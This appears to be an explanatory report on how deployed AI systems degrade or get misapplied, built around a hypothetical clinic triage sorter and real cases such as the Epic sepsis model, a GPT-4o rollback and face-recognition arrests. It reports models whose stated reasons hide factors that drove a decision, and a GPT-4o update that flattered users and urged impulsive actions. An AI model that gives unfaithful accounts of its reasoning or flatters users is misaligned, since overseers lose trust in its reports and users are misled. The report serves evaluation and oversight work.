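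Developers and integrators have some defences. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a training method that keeps the student close to the original model early in training, which greatly reduced the transfer in small open models while preserving much of the intended improvement. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies an acquired trait from the LoRA add-on itself, without the training data. The clinic can do neither, because it has no access to the training or the parameters. It also has more pressing concerns, since most of this research is about models' preferences for particular animals, and none of it shows a message sorter missing a heart attack.

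### Do a model's stated reasons reveal the influence?

The simplest safeguard would be to have the model write out its reasoning before it answers, as many models do. If the reasoning included "this patient uses slang, so the problem is probably minor", a nurse could catch the mistake.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for factors that change a decision without appearing among the stated reasons. They gave seven models pairs of job, loan or university applications that differed in one respect. In one pair of loan applications, the only difference was a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one on the stated grounds that the applicant's debts were too high, and approved the other on the grounds that good credit outweighed the same debts. A loan officer who read only one of these explanations would have found it sensible.

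Over 2,500 applications, that model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Its responses cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. Two Gemma models favoured formally written loan applications by 3.3 and 4.4 points, and their responses mostly didn't mention the writing style either. The effects are small, and some unstated factors may be legitimate. But a bank would probably not have found any of these effects, even by reading every explanation.

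Other researchers have planted the influence themselves, so they know what an honest explanation should mention. They ask a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a hint towards one option, and check whether a model that switches to that option acknowledges the hint. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young tested 12 open models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Some models therefore report most of these hints, and a buyer could reasonably ask how a particular model scores.

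In a keyword count, the models acknowledged the hint about 87.5% of the time in their working text but only about 28.6% of the time in their final answers. If the clinic's product shows nurses a label and a one-line reason, they see the less revealing text. The 87.5% figure may be too high, because a model can repeat a hint without admitting that it relied on it. Young notes that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates as much as 12.9 percentage points apart.

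Longer reasoning does not reliably remove the influence either. *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) tracked models' answers to matched pairs of cases as the reasoning progressed. Further steps made the model more confident in a fair answer when no biased reasoning had appeared, but strengthened biased reasoning once it had. In the tests on stigmatising notes, Huang and colleagues found that more reasoning reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. Asking the model to first rewrite the note in neutral language worked less well.

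The nurse has therefore found a problem if the stated reasons include something irrelevant, but has learned little if they include only symptoms.

### A perturbation test on one message

The nurse sees only one output. In a perturbation test, the tester changes something that should not matter, runs the system again and checks whether the output changes. Suppose a patient has sent the clinic this message, which a nurse considers urgent: "I've had a tight feeling in my chest since this morning and I get out of breath on the stairs. I'm 58 and I take tablets for blood pressure."

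First, the clinic writes the variants. Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) published instructions the clinic could borrow in *The MedPerturb Dataset*. For a colourful tone, they told a model to add exclamations such as "hey" and "wow" and intensifiers such as "really" and "very". For an uncertain tone, the model added hedges such as "kind of" and "maybe".

Next, a nurse checks that each variant still describes the same problem. "Hey, so, wow, I've had a tight feeling in my chest since this morning" passes. "A really tight feeling" fails because it reports a worse symptom, even though it follows the published instruction exactly. "I've maybe had a tight feeling" is doubtful, since a nurse might want to ask whether the patient had one at all. For this message, the clinic should leave out the gender swap, because sex can affect the risk of heart disease.

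Because the same message can get different labels on different runs, the clinic then sends each version several times. Invented results might look like this:

| Version | Labelled urgent in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Original | 19 |
| Typos and extra spaces | 18 |
| Colourful tone | 11 |

The gap between 19 and 18 could easily be due to chance. A gap as large as the one between 19 and 11 would occur less than once in 100 such comparisons if tone made no difference. A few exclamations reduced this patient's chance of being classed as urgent from nearly certain to about even.

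One message cannot show whether the problem is general, so the clinic repeats the test on, say, 500 old messages, pairing each original with a colourful version. Arcuschin and colleagues analyse such pairs with McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs whose labels differ and compares how many changed in each direction. Suppose the labels differ in 30 pairs, with the colourful version dropping from urgent to routine in 24 and rising from routine to urgent in six. If tone had no consistent effect, the split should be near 15 to 15, and one at least as uneven as 24 to six would occur about once in 700 trials. The net effect is (24 − 6) / 500, or 3.6 percentage points fewer urgent labels for colourful messages.

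McNemar's test would not flag an even split, but 30 patients' labels would still have depended on their writing style or on chance. To find out which, the clinic can resend the 500 originals unchanged. If 28 labels change anyway, tone is not the main problem.

The clinic should test its nurses too. *The MedPerturb Dataset* found that models were more sensitive to gender and tone than its human readers were, but the humans were more sensitive to AI-written summaries. When they read a summary instead of the original case, they recommended fewer tests and referrals and more care at home. If the clinic's product summarises messages for the nurses, the summaries may influence them even when every label is right.

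None of this requires access to the model's parameters, so the clinic can do it as well as the developer can, using its own patients' messages. Much of it can also be done before launch, but a perturbation test can reveal only the influences that somebody thinks to try. Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model propose candidates after reading 30 applications per task, and it proposed some that earlier researchers had not tested, such as fluency in Spanish. They acknowledge that their method will miss anything the model doesn't propose. Once the system is in use, the nurses' corrections are another source of candidates. If several of the messages they move out of the routine pile were dictated to a phone and have no punctuation, the clinic can test unpunctuated variants next.

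## Why does a system that passed its tests get worse in use?

The clinic's sorter caught 90% of urgent messages in tests before launch. That result holds for the system as it was then and for messages like those in the test. Patients, medical advice and software all change, so the catch rate can fall even if nobody at the clinic changes the sorter's settings.

### Three kinds of change

Write *x* for a message, *y* for its correct label and *f*(*x*) for the label the system gives it. The error rate is then

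error rate = Σₓ *P*(*x*) × *P*(*y* ≠ *f*(*x*) | *x*)

The formula multiplies the frequency of each possible message by the chance that the system labels it wrongly, then adds up the results. The error rate can therefore change when any of three things changes: the mix of messages, *P*(*x*); the chance that a given message is urgent, *P*(*y*|*x*); or the system, *f*.

**The inputs change.** Suppose the sorter catches 95% of the urgent messages that patients type and 70% of those they dictate to a phone. If patients type 80% of their urgent messages, the overall catch rate is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. If the dictated share then rises to half, the catch rate falls to 82.5%, even though the sorter handles each kind of message as well as before. The clinic then misses 14 urgent messages a day instead of eight.

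Many changes in the inputs do no harm. During a flu outbreak, messages about coughs might triple, making the inbox quite different from the test set. If the sorter handles those messages as well as it handles the rest, it will still catch 90%. An alarm that compared new messages with old ones would go off anyway, even though the sorter was working as well as before.

**The correct answers change.** Suppose a manufacturer recalls an inhaler because some of them release no medicine. The message "Can I get another blue inhaler before the weekend?" was routine before the recall, but now a nurse needs to see it at once. Patients still send the same messages at the same rate, so comparing new inputs with old ones won't reveal the problem, and the system keeps labelling the message "routine" as it learned to do. Someone has to compare the system's labels with up-to-date correct answers to find this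 failure.

**The system changes.** The integrator may edit the standing prompt, or the developer may replace the model or reconfigure its servers. The system then labels the same message differently, even though the correct answer hasn't changed.

The clinic's trouble with Spanish messages could have any of these causes. New patients may have arrived from a country where people describe symptoms differently, an illness that used to be mild may have become dangerous in that community, or the integrator may have shortened the prompt and cut a line about translation. If the clinic knows only that its catch rate fell from nine in ten to four in ten, it does not yet know what to ask the integrator to fix.

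### The Epic Sepsis Model

The best-known example of a medical model falling short of its developer's figures is Epic Systems' model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. Epic, an American supplier of hospital record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

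Wong, Otles and colleagues checked the model at the University of Michigan's hospitals and published the results in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. They compared its scores with outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). About one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis.

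The model may have worked poorly at Michigan from the start, rather than getting worse over time. The change was between the places where Epic developed the model and the place that used it. The formula still applies, because both the patients and the meaning of their data can differ between hospitals. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest further reasons. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, although a doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect an infection. Epic had also tested the model against labels that did not come from clinical criteria.

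*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUROCs in outside evaluations of the sepsis model's first version ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. A good result at one hospital was therefore weak evidence that the model would work well at another.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. The first version used the same fixed coefficients everywhere, but *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the second as trained on each hospital's own data. The 2026 study by Wong and colleagues tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, each of which had tuned it on local records. To compare the sites, the researchers set each one's cut-off so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

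| Health system | AUROC | Cut-off score that catches 60% of cases | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The second version is clearly better. On the same patients, the first version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Epic's own figures for the second version, 0.83 to 0.86, are fairly close to the independent ones. But the cut-offs differ so much between hospitals that one could not safely copy another's. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. False alarms also remain common. Staff would have to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours.

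The study collected its data straight after each site switched to the new version, so it cannot show whether performance will last. The new version also helps only the hospitals that install it, and Epic reported that in August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using the first version, four years after the Michigan study.

### When a warning prevents what it predicted

A model's measured accuracy can also change because people act on its outputs. Suppose the clinic's nurses have no time to label old messages, so the clinic counts a message as urgent if the sender goes to an emergency department within a week. The system puts 180 of the day's 1,000 messages in the urgent pile, including 72 of the 80 that are truly urgent. Without a quick reply, all 80 of those patients would go to an emergency department, and nobody else would. The nurses reply quickly to the whole urgent pile, which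 keeps 54 of the 72 out of the emergency department.

| | If nobody replied quickly | With the nurses' quick replies |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency visits from the urgent pile | 72 of 180 | 18 of 180 |
| Emergency visits from the routine pile | 8 of 820 | 8 of 820 |
| Measured catch rate | 72 of 80 (90%) | 18 of 26 (69%) |
| Share of "urgent" labels that look correct | 40% | 10% |

The system has not changed and still catches 90% of urgent messages, but the catch rate measured from the records is 69%. If the nurses had kept all 72 patients out of hospital, the measured rate would have been zero.

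Retraining on these records could harm patients. Messages like those in the urgent pile now seem to lead to an emergency visit 10% of the time instead of 40%, because the records leave out the effect of the nurse's call. A model trained on these records would rate a tight chest as much less dangerous than it is. If its scores for such messages fell below the cut-off, nobody would call those patients until the next day, and more of them would end up in hospital.

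Alerts can also make a system seem more accurate than it is. In the 2026 sepsis study, a patient counted as having sepsis only if they showed signs of organ trouble and doctors had ordered a laboratory culture and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, which makes the alert more likely to count as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their accuracy figures. They think a large effect is unlikely because recorded sepsis rates stayed close to historical ones and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the first version.

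They also note that the problem has no standard solution. The clinic could ask a nurse who sees neither the label nor the outcome to judge whether a message was urgent when it arrived. Withholding the labels for a random share of messages would give more reliable figures, but few clinics would do this because it could delay care for a patient with chest pain.

### Changes on the supplier's side

A clinic can at least see its own patients and staff. It has a much poorer view of the companies that run its model.

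In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

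Before launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But it generally scored well on the standard evaluations, no launch test specifically checked for sycophancy, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI trusted the users over the testers, but the users' approval was weak evidence because approval ratings had probably helped make the model sycophantic.

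The rollout began on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. It started restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours, so the faulty version was in use for roughly five days. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and had not actively announced it.

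Faults in the servers can make outputs worse even if nobody retrains the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes three such faults in the service that runs its Claude models:

- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic raised the share to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic began deploying a fix on 4 September.
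- From 25 August to 2 September, a wrong setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A user who asked a question in English might find Thai characters in the middle of the answer.
- In late August, new code for choosing tokens exposed a hidden fault that sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration. Anthropic reversed the change for one model on 4 September and for another on 12 September.

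Users noticed the faults first and began complaining in early August. Anthropic could not at first tell these complaints from the usual ones, and it opened an investigation only late in the month. Its evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake in a longer answer. The symptoms also differed between platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), records the matter as resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault began.

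The clinic's sorter could not have recovered, because its whole answer is one word. If the model scores a message as 83% urgent and 17% routine, removing the most probable token leaves "routine". A nurse would have seen an ordinary label, without an obvious sign of error like the Thai characters a programmer can spot in English text.

A similar decline occurred in spring 2026, this time because of the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its programming tool, Claude Code, to three changes. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster, then reversed this on 7 April after users objected. On 26 March, Anthropic introduced a bug that made the model forgetful and repetitive. Once a session had been idle for more than an hour, the bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning,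 and this continued until 10 April. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short, but removed it four days later because the instruction had made the code worse.

The first change was a deliberate trade-off, which Anthropic explained in the product. The other two got past extensive checks. The instruction about length had gone through several weeks of internal testing, but engineers found the harm only when they ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. The memory bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test. Two unrelated experiments then made the bug hard to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most of the sessions where staff might have encountered it.

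The companies responsible wrote all three accounts and chose what to disclose. Some outside evidence supports the 2026 account. Fortune (2026) reported that customers had cancelled subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chip maker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". But three published cases cannot show how often a supplier's changes do harm, because suppliers cannot report faults they never notice.

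### Detecting an unannounced change

A customer can test a model for changes without waiting for an announcement. One way is to ask it the same exam questions every day, but this gets expensive. A project called DailyBench tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper way to detect changes to a model. The test sends the model the single letter "x" and requests one token in reply, along with the logarithms of the probabilities of the leading candidates. Rounding makes these numbers vary a little between requests, so the test averages them over several requests and checks whether the averages have changed more than random variation would explain. Almost any change to a model's parameters affects these numbers, even if the change was unrelated to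 the letter "x".

The researchers tested this method on 290 slightly altered versions of five small open models. It distinguished altered models from originals with an AUROC of 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a set of algebra questions and 0.670 for a method that compares longer answers. Hourly checks for a year would cost about $0.14 with this method, $332 with the algebra questions, and $146 with the longer answers.

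They then watched 189 endpoints (the internet addresses through which companies offer particular models) for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, a rate of nearly one per endpoint per year. All but three affected open models, and none affected the 19 endpoints run by OpenAI. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 37 were real. The researchers say they contacted four companies. Two did not reply and two would not share details, although one of those said it makes changes regularly.

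The main obstacle is that only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, returned probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only the words of the answer. It works by finding "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely reply.

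Near-ties between tokens are excellent for detecting changes to a model, although they are a problem for a clinic that wants stable labels. At an exact tie, each of the two tokens has a 50% chance. At a temperature of 0.01, a change to the model that moves the gap between their scores from 0 to 0.05 raises the leading token's chance to over 99%. If a token already led by a full point, the same change would leave its chance at practically 100%, so nobody would notice.

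The researchers find border inputs by sending many short random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that get more than one answer. They record 50 answers to each of five such prompts. Each check then repeats the five prompts three times and compares the new answers with the old ones. Using several prompts reduces false alarms. If two tokens are still exactly tied, three answers will all agree by chance a quarter of the time, but the chance of this for all five prompts is (1/4)⁵, or about one in 1,000.

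In tests on altered open models, this method had an AUROC of 0.9 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The best rival that used only the words of the answer reached 0.61 at that price and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. The researchers found border inputs on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. They had chosen mostly cheap endpoints, so the share may differ for the most expensive models. They also watched 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice that the provider Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model.

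If the model is open, the customer can also run a genuine copy and compare its answers with the supplier's. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this with queries that are hard to recognise as a test, so a dishonest supplier cannot easily serve the genuine model only to the tester. A clinic whose product runs on a closed model cannot make this comparison because it has no copy to run.

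These methods are good at detecting a swapped or retrained model, but they would probably have missed some of Anthropic's faults. When misrouting affected 0.8% of requests, a check of 15 requests had only an 11% chance of reaching a wrong server at all, and one odd answer could easily be mistaken for random variation. The memory bug appeared only in long sessions that had been idle for an hour, and a one-word test never creates those conditions.

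An alarm also doesn't show whether the new version is better or worse. The clinic can find out by running a few hundred old messages, already labelled by its nurses, through the whole product and looking for a drop in its score too large to be chance. It would need to update the labels first. After the inhaler recall, the old labels would still count "routine" as the right answer to a request for the recalled inhaler, so an unchanged system would score about as well as before.

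## How does a working system come to be misapplied?

A system that sorts a clinic's messages can work as well as it did at launch and still do harm if the clinic starts using its scores for something nobody tested. This rarely takes a reckless decision, because the scores already exist, reusing them takes no extra work, and the new use looks much like the old one.

Suppose the clinic takes over a children's practice and connects its inbox to the sorter. The integrator tested the product on messages from adults about themselves. A father writes that his baby is "very quiet today and not interested in milk", which should worry a nurse far more than the same words about a grown man. The product may handle such messages well, but the 90% catch rate is no evidence that it will, because the test set contained no messages about babies.

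The users can change as well as the patients. A clinic that is pleased with its sorter might put the same language model on its website, so that patients can ask whether they need to come in. Bean and colleagues tested something close to this in a randomised experiment, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). Members of the British public read medical scenarios and said what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some had a language model, and the others used whatever they normally would at home. When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, they usually named a relevant condition. People who consulted the same models named one much less often, and no more often than people without them. Some left out important symptoms, and some missed a correct suggestion among several. The participants were acting out illnesses they did not have,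 and the models dated from 2024, so real patients with newer models may do better. Still, the models' scores when tested alone were a poor guide to how well people would do with them.

An organisation can extend a system to new decisions so gradually that nobody notices the change of purpose. The clinic's managers first used urgency scores to plan staffing, then to refuse appointments. Such a change can also shift legal duties onto the organisation that makes it. Something similar happened with NarxCare, an American tool that scores patients' risk of opioid misuse and overdose. According to *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), its supplier says the score should inform decisions about care, not automate them. But many states require doctors and pharmacists to consult the program before they prescribe controlled drugs, and in some states law enforcement can access the data without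 a warrant. Doctors who fear for their licences therefore rely heavily on the score, and some patients with severe pain struggle to get their medicine.

Staff can also bring in a system that the organisation never approved. A nurse with 40 messages left at six in the evening might paste one into a chatbot on a personal account and ask whether the message can wait until morning. The clinic would have no test results for that chatbot and no record that the nurse used it. *The Mitigating ‘Hidden’ AI Risks Toolkit* (Government Communications, 2025), which British civil servants wrote after building their own AI assistant, warns that such private, unchecked use tends to go unnoticed until it causes a crisis. The toolkit argues from imagined scenarios, so it doesn't show how common the practice is.

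### What incident records count

Hoffmann, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), used the AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection of more than 1,200 incidents, mostly from news reports, to study how AI causes harm. Hoffmann reviewed more than 200 of them, identified six mechanisms of harm, and then checked them on a random sample of 200 incidents. These mechanisms only partly match the distinction between malfunction and misapplication.

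| CSET mechanism | What it covers | Malfunction or misapplication? |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | Systems that developers build to do harm | Neither: the system does what its developer intended |
| AI misuse | Malicious use against the developer's intentions | Misapplication, but only the malicious kind |
| Attacks on AI systems | Cyberattacks that change what a system does | Usually malfunction, which somebody causes on purpose |
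| AI failures | Errors, declining performance and bias | Mostly malfunction, with some misapplication |
| Failures of human oversight | People fail to notice or overrule a bad output | Either |
| Integration harm | A working system in a setting that does not suit it | Misapplication |

The clinic's managers mean no harm, so their appointment policy would count as integration harm in this scheme rather than misuse. One of Hoffmann's real examples is a Starbucks scheduling system that matched staff to predicted customer numbers. It left workers with changing shifts, short notice and unpredictable pay.

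AI failures were by far the most common mechanism, accounting for 89 of the 200 incidents. The category is too broad to show that malfunction is a much bigger problem than misapplication. Hoffmann takes the figure as a sign that organisations keep using AI for purposes it cannot yet reliably serve, which is misapplication. The category also includes at least eleven wrongful arrests after face-recognition matches, where what the police did with the match mattered at least as much as the match itself.

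The database also depends on what journalists choose to cover. Hoffmann expects it to underrepresent integration harm, because even a thousand awkward shift schedules make duller news than one man in jail.

### From a face match to five months in jail

Face-recognition software converts a picture of an unknown person into a list of numbers, compares it with the numbers for stored pictures, and returns the most similar faces. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), from a lawsuit over a wrongful arrest in Florida, points out that a similarity score of 93% does not mean a 93% chance that the two pictures show the same person. If the culprit's picture is not in the database, every face the software returns belongs to somebody else.

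Searching a larger database produces more false matches. One Florida police database held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. If the software wrongly accepted only one comparison in a million, a single search would still return nearly 40 pictures of the wrong people, all of whom would look much like the culprit. A detective could use that list to investigate further, but it would be a terrible basis for an arrest.

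The case of Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, began with several bank frauds in and around Fargo, North Dakota, in 2025. Police in West Fargo, a separate city, were investigating a similar fraud. They ran the photo from a fake identity card that a suspect had used through Clearview AI, a service that searches billions of pictures collected from the internet. Sottile reports in *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman* that the search produced "a potential suspect with similar features to Angela Lipps", who lived more than 1,000 miles away.

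West Fargo passed the result to Fargo's detectives, who wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also searched with surveillance pictures of the suspect. According to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma Jailed* (2026), a detective then checked the result by comparing the surveillance video with Lipps's social media pictures and licence photo. A judge signed a warrant on 1 July 2025, and police in Tennessee arrested Lipps on 14 July.

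Lipps spent more than three months in a Tennessee jail before officers took her to North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. Fargo police say they could not establish whether a probation violation or a fight over extradition lengthened her stay in the Tennessee jail. Her defence lawyer then found bank records that placed her in Tennessee at the time of the frauds. The prosecutor, the detective and the judge agreed on 23 December to drop the charges, and she left jail the next day.

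It took the police three more months to work out what had happened. KVRR's *Fargo Police admit errors in Angela Lipps investigation, implement new AI policy* reported that they first said detectives had used a system at a state intelligence centre. In March 2026, the chief, Dave Zibolski, explained that the match had come from West Fargo's system, which the department's leaders had not known about. He had learned only the week before that nobody had run the surveillance pictures. The department sent them to the state centre, which returned other potential suspects.

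#### What the terms and the policy said

Clearview's terms warned against this kind of reliance. A copy from June 2024, a year before the arrest, describes search results as "indicative," says the product is not meant to be the only means of identifying someone, and makes the customer responsible for corroborating results through further research (Clearview AI, 2024). A newer version, in City of North Port's *Notice of Intent to Award a Sole/Single Source Procurement* (2026), requires customers to verify results independently before relying on them in any legal process. Both copies come from other customers' contracts, so West Fargo's may differ in detail.

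The North Port documents also contain a sales statement that the software "consistently achieved greater than 99% accuracy across all demographics". A footnote explains that this refers to government tests on particular kinds of image, such as mugshots and visa photos, but a detective would probably remember the 99% better than the footnote.

Another weakness of the warnings was that they were part of an agreement with Clearview's customer, West Fargo. The detectives who sought the warrant worked for a department that did not have the product, so they had no particular reason to have read the agreement.

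The Fargo Police Department's written policy on face recognition dates from 25 March 2026, eight months after the arrest. The policy, *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026), lets officers use results only as investigative leads, forbids arrests based solely on them and bars officers from using other police departments' systems.

#### Malfunction or misapplication?

It is unclear whether Clearview's software made a mistake. The match was correct if the photo on the fake ID was of Lipps, perhaps copied from the internet. If the photo was of somebody who looked like her, the match was wrong, though in a way that the terms describe as normal. In either case, the match would not have shown the police who was in the bank, because, as Zibolski said in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026), the person who uses a fake ID need not be the person in its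 photo.

West Fargo's police had the same match but charged nobody because they lacked enough evidence. The two departments differed in what they did with the match, so this was misapplication whether or not the software also erred, and a more accurate search would not have prevented it. Zibolski found no sign of malicious conduct and suggested "a lack of knowledge" or an oversight, according to KFGO's *Fargo Police Chief Dave Zibolski gives update on Angela Lipps investigation* (2026).

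The legal outcome is still open. Lipps sued the city of Fargo and a detective in September 2026, and by early December the city had asked the court to dismiss the $10 million claim, as Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026) reported. The police have said they may refile the charges if further investigation supports doing so.

A written policy might have helped, but other departments had one and still face lawsuits. In Florence, Kentucky, police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024 after a face recognition match, and prosecutors dropped the charges once he showed that he had not been at the bank. He says in his complaint that the department's policy already allowed officers to use matches only as leads. In November 2026, a federal judge let the case proceed and wrote that the constitution forbids arrests "based on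 nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The detective denies wrongdoing.

The Florida complaint describes how such a policy can fail. Jacksonville Beach police had an order that called matches "strictly investigative leads". But according to the complaint, the order did not specify what evidence officers needed before seeking a warrant, when a picture was too poor to search with, or what they had to tell the judge. An officer could believe that a quick look at two photos was enough to comply.

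The complaint cites 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed false face matches. Nobody knows how many searches the police have run or how many wrongful arrests never became public, so the count is weak evidence of how often such arrests happen.

### Is a human in the loop enough?

A common safeguard against misapplication is to keep a "human in the loop", a person who checks each output before anyone acts on it. In Fargo, a detective, a prosecutor and a judge were all in the loop. People often check poorly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. A related habit is anchoring, which means starting from the machine's answer and not moving far from it.

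Hoffmann gives an example from Britain, where immigrants had to pass an English test run by the company ETS. To catch people who had sent someone else to take the test, ETS used software that looked for the same voice on several recordings. Over three years, the software flagged 97% of recordings as suspicious. ETS declared a flagged test invalid only if two staff members agreed. It declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid and labelled the rest questionable. The government then cancelled thousands of visas and began deportations.

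Reviewers could learn almost nothing from those flags about who had cheated. If a share *c* of all test-takers cheated, cheaters made up at most *c* / 0.97 of the flagged recordings, even if the software caught every one of them. For example, if 10% cheated overall, at most 10.3% of the flagged people did.

Automation bias is a plausible explanation for what the reviewers did, but the case does not prove it. Nobody gave the same recordings to other reviewers without the flags, and it is unclear whether the staff had any training in comparing voices. Someone who had looked at the total would have seen the problem at once, but it was much harder to see from one recording at a time.

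#### When the second check repeats the first

Even a careful reviewer adds little if the review relies on the same information as the output. Police often show a witness a photo line-up that includes the person the software found. As the Florida complaint explains, the software picks that person because they look like the culprit, and the police then add other people who look like that person. An innocent match will therefore probably look more like the culprit than anyone else in the line-up does. In more than half of the 15 known wrongful arrests, a witness picked the wrong match from such a line-up.

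Suppose, using invented numbers, that a witness picks the real culprit from a line-up of six 80% of the time. If an innocent suspect looks no more like the culprit than the other five do, the witness picks that suspect about one time in six. A pick then multiplies the odds of guilt by 0.8 ÷ 0.167, or nearly five. If the innocent suspect is a close lookalike whom witnesses pick 60% of the time, a pick multiplies the odds by only 0.8 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.3. This second identification then gives the police hardly any more evidence than they had before.

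The Fargo detective's comparison of the video with Lipps's pictures had the same flaw. Bank records did not, because they had nothing to do with her face, but nobody checked them in July, and what they showed came out only in December.

#### Time, expertise and authority

Reviewers also need enough time, relevant expertise and the authority to disagree, as the British toolkit argues. At the clinic, a lack of time alone can make review ineffective. On the day described earlier, the system put 820 messages in the routine pile, eight of them urgent. A nurse who spent 30 seconds on each would need almost seven hours. At five seconds each, the nurse would need little more than an hour, but would be skimming for an urgent message that appears about once in 100, after a long run of messages that the system sorted correctly.

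Driver-assistance systems show the same problem, but it unfolds faster. Hoffmann describes how American safety investigators found many crashes in which the system handed control back to the driver less than one second before impact. Although a driver was technically supervising, that was too little time for anyone to do much.

Reviewers need the authority to overrule a system because disagreeing with it can get them into trouble. A doctor who ignores a high NarxCare score might have to explain the decision to the police, but nobody is likely to ask about a patient who went without painkillers. A reviewer in that position may follow an output they can see is wrong.

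#### What helps

Explanations and training, the obvious remedies, have a mixed record. Hoffmann cites research in which explanations of an AI system's output, which should help people spot errors, sometimes made their biases worse. Training has risks too. People who knew little about AI relied on it more, but those who knew a lot tended to distrust it too much, which also made their decisions less accurate. If a clinic simply tells its nurses to be sceptical, they may start to overrule correct labels.

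Changing what the reviewer has to do looks more promising. A nurse could read a sample of messages and judge their urgency before seeing the label, so that the label doesn't influence the judgment. For decisions with serious consequences, an organisation can require evidence that the system did not use. According to the Florida complaint, Detroit and Indiana forbid arrests based only on a face match followed by a photo line-up. Fargo's new policy requires officers to record how else they identified a person, such as through phone data or bank records, and to review the case with a supervisor before it goes to a prosecutor. These rules address the right weakness, but there is no evidence yet of how well officers follow them.

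A human reviewer can catch errors when they have independent information, time to use it and permission to reject the system's output. Without these, the review is mostly a formality.

### Why the dashboard looks normal

Misapplication is hard to detect with technical monitoring because the system itself may be working. Suppose the clinic's dashboard shows the number of messages processed, the response time, the share labelled urgent and the catch rate in a weekly sample. None of these numbers changes on the day the managers start refusing appointments to patients who score below 0.1. The average wait for an appointment may even fall, since fewer patients are getting one.

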